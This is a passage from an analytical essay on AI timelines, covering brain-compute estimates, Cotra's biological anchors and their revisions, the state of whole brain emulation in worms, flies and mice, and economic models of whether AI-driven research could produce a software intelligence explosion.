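Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked a more careful question. He wanted to know how many operations would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and not how many the brain itself performs. His main method estimates what it would take to model the brain's signals:

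| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total, in FLOP per second | $10^{13}$ | $10^{17}$ |

A spike is the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals. Working out when each neuron fires adds computation in the same range, and Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within that range too. Most of the gap between Kurzweil's higher estimate and Moravec's disappears at these spike rates. At 0.1 to 1 spike a second and one operation per spike, Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections need $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations a second.

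Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. The high figures come from doubts about how simple neurons are. One group of researchers needed a seven-layer neural network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network used about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per second, or $2 \times 10^{21}$ for 100 billion neurons. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because a smaller network might do as well and a task may not depend on every detail of a cell's behaviour.

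The same method can also give an answer that is much too high. Carlsmith applies it to Nvidia's V100 chip as if nobody knew how the chip worked. The chip has 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. Its real capacity is about $10^{14}$, lower by a factor of 200,000. If neurons are as far below the level that matters as transistors are, the estimates for the brain could be far too high.

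Landauer's principle puts a rough ceiling on how much the brain can compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than this. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as airtight, and a digital computer might need many operations to imitate something that chemistry does with little energy.

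### What the disagreement is worth in years

Each factor of two in the target moves the date by one doubling time. The disagreements above therefore translate into years as follows:

| Disagreement | Factor | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's figure or Kurzweil's | 200 | 8 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| Carlsmith's range, $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | 10,000 | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |
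| From $10^{13}$ to $10^{21}$ | 100 million | 27 years | 40 years | 53 years |

Moravec and Kurzweil both assumed that computing per dollar was doubling every year or faster. At that pace, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computation shifts the forecast date for matching it by little more than three years. If doubling takes two years, which is closer to the recent record, a forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's range is left with about 27 years of uncertainty, even with perfect knowledge of future chips.

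### From running a mind to training one

A computer as fast as a brain also needs software, and in machine learning most software comes from training. Carlsmith gives the example of the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify one picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had similarly imagined factories where computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own would train its programs, but he based his forecast date on the cost of the robot's computer.

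Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training cost in a 2020 draft report. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Where the compute estimate comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes between birth and adulthood | 5% |
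| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples that last seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours to weeks | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples that last months to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

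The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI's summary explains, covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a brain performs $10^{24}$ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, though Cotra set her central figure for this anchor well above that product. For the three horizon anchors, training compute is roughly

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

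where $F$ is the compute needed to run the network for one second, $H$ is the horizon and $D$ is the number of examples. The horizon is how long the network has to run before training can tell whether it did well. As an illustration, take $F = 10^{15}$ and $D = 10^{14}$. One-second examples then require $10^{29}$ FLOP, week-long ones about $6 \times 10^{34}$, and year-long ones about $3 \times 10^{36}$.

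Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution for the compute required. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year, based on spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Her estimated chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer could afford the required compute by then. The blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), reports her results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

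The median has since moved much earlier. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), Cotra brought her estimate forward to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up research, gave 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's newer data into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Most of the change comes from algorithms, not biology. Cotra had assumed algorithms improved by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's result for the image classifier AlexNet, which works out at 68% a year. She expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly. Alexander thinks she should have adjusted the other way, since AlexNet's performance was an easy target with little left to gain. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main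 part of the model.

By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by 12 powers of ten takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Faster growth also makes errors in the biological anchors matter less. If an anchor is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date moves by five years at the first rate and three at the second. If budgets stop rising, growth might fall to 1.9-fold a year, and the same error would move the date by 11 years.

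Crox's result comes from putting the newer data into the old model, and transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the result is not a successful forecast. Alexander observes that 2030 matches current opinion, but that opinion draws on much of the same data. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that models of this kind now give central dates in the 2030s and that nobody has independently validated the influential ones.

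### Whether the comparison means anything

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks comparisons with the brain are almost useless for predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power has been charted. The brain is a single example of what evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very different from an engineer's.

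Yudkowsky's best-known analogy compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in that time. A fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine often can't do the work of a fast serial one. He is therefore confident that a skilled designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain, though he doesn't claim to know when anyone will.

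Researchers have measured how a neural network's performance improves with training compute. This is a good reason to forecast AI from compute, and it arguably makes compute a better guide than energy. But these scaling laws come from tests of networks and contain no biological quantity, so they don't show that the brain provides the right target.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the method differently in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. If known techniques would produce transformative AI with a certain amount of compute, the year when developers can afford that compute is roughly the latest date to expect it, and better ideas can only bring that date forward. The evolution anchor, about $10^{41}$ FLOP in Cotra's report, is so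 large that it is informative as an upper limit even to someone who doubts that engineers will imitate evolution.

The defence works only if that much compute would be enough, which the biological comparison can't establish. It also doesn't apply to Cotra's best-known result, a 50% chance by 2052, because that date is a median, with half the probability on later dates or on never. Only her estimate of an almost 80% chance by 2100 could serve as a bound, and it is a much less striking claim.

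Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make such calculations obsolete. Alexander judges that none had by early 2026, and that progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that 2052 was too late an estimate, because either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones. Forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier.

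### What happened at the thresholds

By the early 2000s, supercomputers had passed $10^{13}$ operations a second, the target Moravec set in the 1980s. He noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had assembled such a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. No human-level AI followed, and Moravec pointed out that nobody had made such machines available for robotics.

Moravec's later target of $10^{14}$ operations a second for $1,000 was reached in about 2022, if one counts the operations that AI uses. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,599 that year and performed about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its matrix circuits, or 103 trillion per $1,000. Its ordinary circuits performed about half as many, at 32 bits. Moravec had said "before 2030", so he was right about speed. He was wrong about memory, since the card has 24 gigabytes and he estimated the brain's memory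 at 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times as much.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second in 2023, but it bought only about 1/200 of that at 16 bits. Even the RTX 5090 of 2025, using 4-bit numbers and skipping zeros, provides only about a twelfth of his figure for $1,000. That target is still years away at his price, though a large company can easily reach it by spending more. One H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to perform the brain's tasks. The largest AI site in May 2026 had the equivalent of 760,000 such chips, or nearly $10^{21}$ operations a second, close to the most he thought those tasks were likely to need.

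Training runs have passed the literal version of the lifetime anchor as well. Carlsmith's range of speeds, over a billion seconds, gives $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP:

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Human lifetimes, at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 500 |

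GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at arithmetic with several digits. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but its 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was only a few minutes. GPT-5, which performed about as well as Grok 4, reached a few hours. Models improved steadily as they passed the thresholds, without suddenly reaching human ability at any of them. The improvement was uneven, and models knew far more than a person but were much less reliable on long tasks.

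Alexander reads METR's results as ruling out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that last seconds and still aren't generally intelligent. But METR's time horizon is the length of task that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is the length of a training example. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is about as short a horizon as possible, and they can now do some tasks that take people hours. Reinforcement learning uses longer examples, but much of this evidence favours the short-horizon anchor.

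Today's models also divide their computing between learning and running in a way no brain does. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations for each token. At 50 tokens a second, it runs on $10^{13}$ FLOP per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, even though training it may have taken the equivalent of many human lifetimes. It also needs far more text. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day reaches about 330 million in 30 years, while the larger training sets that developers have disclosed contain some 36 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Yudkowsky was right about how differently brains and machines would use computation, and a single figure for the brain can't describe both the computing a model needs to learn and the computing it needs to run.

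## Whether copying the brain would reproduce thought

Instead of training the software for a thinking machine, researchers might copy it from a brain. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model from the scan that behaves as that brain would. The case that such a model would think has four steps:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its behaviour depends on its physical structure and activity.
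2. Instruments can record the parts of that structure that matter.
3. A computer can simulate how those parts change from moment to moment.
4. The simulation would therefore respond as the original did, including on tasks that take thought.

Copying the brain appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon have a theory of intelligence, because copying doesn't require one. In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that researchers mainly need a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which those components change. They don't need to know why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is, just as someone can copy a chess program to another computer without knowing how it chooses its moves.

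Steps 2 and 3 depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events below some level of detail don't affect what the brain does. Computers have such a level. To run an old game on a new machine, an emulator reproduces the old processor's instructions and memory and ignores the voltages in its transistors. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, nobody can predict the large movements without also modelling the small ones. If brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation won't work.

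### Copying and other routes

An emulation has to produce the right behaviour for the right internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

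Brain-inspired design borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual's brain. Artificial neural networks began this way, as networks of greatly simplified neurons. AI can also reach the same results by other means, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Today's language models combine the two approaches. They are neural networks, but their developers chose the Transformer because it worked well, not because it resembled a brain.

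Success or failure on one route is weak evidence about the others, so a failure to emulate a worm is no reason to doubt language models. The premise that machines can reproduce human cognition holds if any one route works. The emulation argument gives a reason to think that at least one exists, even if nobody ever discovers the principles of intelligence.

### The roadmap and its computing demands

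Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would then interpret the images by tracing every neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings.

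How much computing this takes depends on where scale separation occurs. The roadmap estimates the computing needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail, and when $1 million would buy enough speed for each. It gives two dates for each level. The earlier extends the trend in supercomputers, whose speed per dollar was rising tenfold every 3.7 years, and the later extends the trend in ordinary computers, where a tenfold rise took 6.4 years.

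| What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Memory, in terabytes | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Currents and ion channels within neurons | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolites and neurotransmitters as well | $10^{25}$ | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
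| Proteins as well | $10^{26}$ | 10 million | 2048 | 2093 |
| Individual molecules | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | 2111 | 2201 |

Estimates of the computing speed required span 28 powers of ten. Most workshop participants expected the right level of detail to lie between spikes and metabolites, but that range still spans seven powers of ten, which would take 25 years to cover on one trend and 45 on the other. The figures are also rough. For example, the factors listed for the spiking model multiply to $10^{19}$, not $10^{18}$.

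Actual progress has fallen between the two trends. In 2022, $1 million bought about 625 Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, which together perform $10^{17}$ operations a second. If speed per dollar doubles every two years, $1 million will buy the spiking model's $10^{18}$ operations a second in about 2029 and the next level's $10^{22}$ in about 2055. Memory is further behind. Those 625 cards hold only 15 terabytes, about 1/500 of what the spiking model needs, although the roadmap expected $1 million to buy enough by 2019. Ordinary memory costs less than the memory on graphics cards but is slower.

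With a bigger budget, computing speed no longer prevents simulation at the spiking level, since the largest AI site of May 2026 exceeds the roadmap's figure several hundredfold. Researchers have also used large clusters to simulate networks approaching the size of a human brain, with simplified neurons and invented wiring. These simulations show that computers can handle a network of that size, but not that it would think.

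### How far each animal has come

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | About 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Large regions, but seldom every cell in them |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
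| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 with one probe |

The worm is the hardest case to explain if computing power is the main obstacle. John White and his colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand, and a home computer can easily simulate 300 neurons. Yet nobody has emulated it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical, but it includes only 136 neurons and reproduces no other behaviour.

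Modellers lack data on how the worm's neurons work. They have measured the electrical properties of only a few, and the wiring diagram leaves out some of the signals. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signal spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. It often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't connected to. No simulation of the worm yet includes the neuropeptides that carry many of these signals.

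Modellers can try to learn the missing rules from recordings, but that takes a lot of data. A neural network trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict their brain activity about 20 time steps ahead, at about 0.7 seconds per step. The results suggest that predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Wiring has been more informative in the fruit fly. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connections of an adult female's brain, with over 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of checking by hand. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned this map into a model with very simple neurons. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and predicted from its chemistry whether it excites or inhibits. The only number they had to adjust was a scaling factor for all synapses, which they set using the fly's known response to sugar.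 The model then matched 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming.

That is good evidence that some circuits' functions can be read from a scan, but much weaker evidence for an emulation of the whole brain. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most effects of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Feeding and grooming are among the fly's best-understood behaviours, so Shiu's team already knew which neurons to examine.

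A start-up, Eon Systems, claims to have gone further by putting an emulated fly brain into a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the fly walks, grooms and drinks. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the brain model is based on Shiu's and that the company had not released the new part, which links the model to the body. (Shiu works for Eon and is also a co-author of the 2025 report on the field.) Without access to that link, outsiders can't judge how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring. If a controller already generates the walking movements, the brain model may do little more than trigger them.

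The same problem affects the many fly demonstrations that spread online in 2026, after scientists released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined videos of virtual flies playing computer games and found that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said the system had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

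Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a stricter test, in which researchers would train an animal, scan its brain and see whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. No fly model has passed it. Success would show that a scan can capture something specific to one individual, which matching the typical behaviour of a species can't show.

In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare structure with activity in the same tissue. But software did most of the tracing, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

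The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. One has a five-year schedule and two microscopes that scan with 91 beams each. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take about 40 to 50 such microscopes. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but a complete map is unlikely to exist by then, so the company would have to fill in most of the wiring from statistics, as the Blue Brain Project did in its model of 4.2 million rat neurons. Such a model may resemble mouse brains in general without copying any particular one.

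### What cheaper computing can and can't fix

Exponentially cheaper computing helps with some of these problems far more than with others:

| Obstacle | Effect of cheaper computing |
|---|---|
| Running the model | Large, though memory and links between chips improve more slowly than speed |
| Storing the images, about an exabyte for a mouse | Large |
| Tracing neurons and correcting errors | Large, because AI can do more of it |
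| Preserving, slicing and imaging tissue | Small; it takes more or faster microscopes |
| Recording neurons deep in a living brain | Small, because tissue scatters light |
| Finding out which biological details matter | Indirect; it takes experiments on animals |

Correcting errors by hand has made up over 95% of the cost of mapping mouse brain tissue. If the share were exactly 95% and AI did all of this work for free, the total cost would fall only 20-fold, because the other 5% would remain. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, and it explains why imaging becomes the next bottleneck. The latest AI methods have already reduced the cost of corrections to about that of imaging.

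The cost of mapping neurons has fallen more slowly than the cost of computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold in about 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. If the cost kept halving at the same rate, it would reach $1 billion in about 15 years for the mouse and 70 for the human.

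Those dates could be too early or too late. Mammals have larger and more complicated neurons than fish larvae, so each neuron should cost more to map. But the recent pace of mapping has been much faster than the average since 1986. In the fly, the human work per neuron fell from 11 hours in a 2018 project to 19 minutes in a 2021 project.

Recording of living brains has improved about 100-fold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Further progress may be harder, because microscopes can resolve individual cells only in about the outer millimetre of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million of its neurons at once. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines activity in small animals, then applying them to larger brains that can be mapped but not fully recorded. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned from a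 fly would hold for a mouse.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that nothing appeared to prevent an attempt to emulate an invertebrate. They were right that a small brain could be mapped, and they listed inferring function from a scan among the open problems. But they expected the most likely limits to be computing power and money for scanning, and neither has been what limits emulation of the worm. They also pointed out that a mass market pays for improvements in chips but not in brain scanning. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, by the 2025 report's estimate.

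### Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil

In 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045, the date Kurzweil predicted. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster hardware isn't enough without software, which would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain or from building an equivalent from scratch. They thought the understanding would come too slowly because of a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

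Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that emulation avoids the brake because scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered this in their article, writing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Research on the worm supports their view. The worm's map has existed for 40 years, and closer study keeps revealing kinds of signalling that the map leaves out. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation needs some understanding of function, if only to decide which data to collect. Research on the fly suggests that the amount needed may be modest for some circuits.

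The complexity brake is a claim about neuroscience, however, and most progress in AI since 2011 has come from systems built without a detailed understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves also listed this route, and their conclusion holds only if it fails too. Even if they are right that people will come to understand the brain slowly, it doesn't follow that human-level AI is far away.

Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as his critics claimed, because its design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each encoding two bits, for a total of nearly 800 megabytes. He estimated that much of this is repetition and that it would compress to about 50 megabytes. He attributed half of that to the brain, which would make the brain's design smaller than many commercial programs.

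He is right that the genome can't specify every connection separately. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take up about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. Most of the wiring must come from rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, together with chance and experience.

But a short description can be very hard to find or to interpret. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and knowing its length doesn't help anyone guess it. The genome also works only inside a cell, whose chemistry turns genes into proteins and proteins into tissue, so anyone who wants to derive a brain from DNA would have to model that process too. The worm's whole genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 25 megabytes, the same as Kurzweil's estimate for the design of the human brain.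 Biologists have had the sequence since 1998 and still can't derive the behaviour of its 300 neurons from it.

The bound also leaves out whatever a brain has learned. Kurzweil answered that machines can learn too, and language models support his answer. A few thousand lines of code can be enough to train a model whose parameters fill hundreds of gigabytes. This is a good argument that a learning machine could have a fairly simple design, but it doesn't help with copying an adult brain, because the scan would have to capture what the brain has learned.

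### Whether a simulation would think

The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating thought doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't get anyone wet. In his best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His written answers convince Chinese speakers outside that he understands the language, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

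Defenders reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room, or that individual neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain don't understand Chinese either. People forecasting performance don't have to settle this, because Searle's example assumes that the answers are good. Simulated rain can't water a real field, but arithmetic and engineering design produce information, so a simulated calculator gives correct sums and a simulated engineer's bridge design would be as useful as the original engineer's.

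Sandberg and Bostrom make the same distinction. In their view, creating an emulation that could do a particular person's job requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, but creating one with conscious experience requires assuming that different physical systems can have the same mental states. That assumption matters to people who hope to survive as emulations or who worry that emulations could suffer.

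Another objection concerns how well an emulation would perform. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that the brain's behaviour depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate. If so, even a model built from a perfect scan would fail at some tasks. Emulations of small animals could provide evidence on this, but researchers would first have to rule out incomplete data as the more ordinary explanation for any failure.

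## Diminishing returns to research, and machines that do research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density doubled about every two years throughout, so each unit of effort came to add only about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

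Over the roughly 43 years studied, research effort doubled about every ten years, and each doubling of transistor density took about 14% more effort than the one before. If effort had stayed at its early level, and assuming that doubling the effort always doubles the pace, density would have doubled about 10 times in that period instead of 21. A chart of transistor counts doesn't show this rise in effort because it measures only output.

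In Kurzweil's model, growing resources accelerate progress, but in the chip industry an 18-fold increase in research only kept the pace constant. Companies can't raise research effort by 7% a year forever while the world's population grows by less than 1%, so the trend must eventually slow unless something other than people does the research. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be one solution, whether engineers copy it from a brain or train it on text.

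### When machines supply the research

Economists who study this question often use a simple growth equation. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let $R$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{1-b}R^{l}$$

Here $k$ is a constant and $b$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The return to effort, $l$, is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Dividing both sides by $S$ gives a growth rate of $kR^l/S^b$, so effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. Whitfill and colleagues' model of algorithmic progress has the same form, with compute for experiments in place of research effort.

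Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. $R$ is then proportional to $S$, and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{l-b}$. Growth accelerates only if

$$r = \frac{l}{b} > 1$$

Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{b(1-r)}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that $b = 1$ and that the first doubling takes a year.

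| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% slower | 30 years | 273 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.07 | 5% quicker | 8.1 years | 13 years |
| 1.2 | 13% quicker | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

Kurzweil's basic derivation amounts to assuming that $r$ is exactly 1. At $r = 1.2$, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, though physical limits would stop the process first. Researchers call growth that keeps accelerating with fixed chips and a fixed human workforce a software intelligence explosion. The name can be misleading because the acceleration may be slow. At $r = 1.07$, a thousandfold improvement takes eight years, compared with ten at $r = 1$.

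$r$ can exceed 1 even when research productivity is falling. When growth is steady, $R^l$ and $S^b$ in $kR^l/S^b$ grow at the same rate, so $r$ equals the number of times $S$ doubles for each doubling of $R$. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find has an $r$ of about 5. Chips didn't set off an explosion because the research was done by people, whose number grew slowly.

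### Estimating the returns for AI software

The same method works for AI. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a common way to estimate $r$ is to divide the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. If inputs triple every year and algorithms improve threefold, $r$ is 1. If algorithms improve tenfold, $r$ is $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include both threefold and tenfold improvements per year, so uncertainty about past software progress also makes it uncertain whether an explosion will happen.

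Using a single $r$ also assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two ways AI can improve. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

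Neither is enough alone. Suppose AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and has unlimited compute. People still have to do the rest, and total research can rise by a factor of at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%. If capability rises without efficiency, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks and does less on each.

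Capability and efficiency each have their own $r$, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli relies on existing studies of algorithmic progress. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and assumes that the share of research tasks that take longer than a given time falls as a power of that time. Each doubling of the horizon then removes a fixed fraction of the tasks that only people can do.

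| | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

When Tadepalli drew values at random from these ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of all draws.

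His estimate for capability may be too high. METR's main trend comes from tidy tasks that a program can score, and OpenAI's agents have become reliable on real research much more slowly. But the returns for capability could be two-thirds lower than he estimates and still be above 1, while his estimate for efficiency has almost no room for error.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a related paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in July 2026. The paper, which is on METR's website, examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. METR describes it as a model of how AI may accelerate AI research. According to Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish capability from efficiency, but they focus on directly measuring how research responds to better AI. Tadepalli instead derives this response from assumptions about individual tasks,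 which lets him use historical data but requires more assumptions.

### Whether growing training runs inflate the estimate

Some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, and this could bias every estimate of $r$ upwards. Past efficiency gains came partly from using these inventions in larger and larger runs. During a software explosion, compute would stay roughly constant, so that source of gains would disappear.

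Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months and compute grows only a little in between. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the bias, it should test the 2026 methods on a model trained with only $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 methods might need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, so the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

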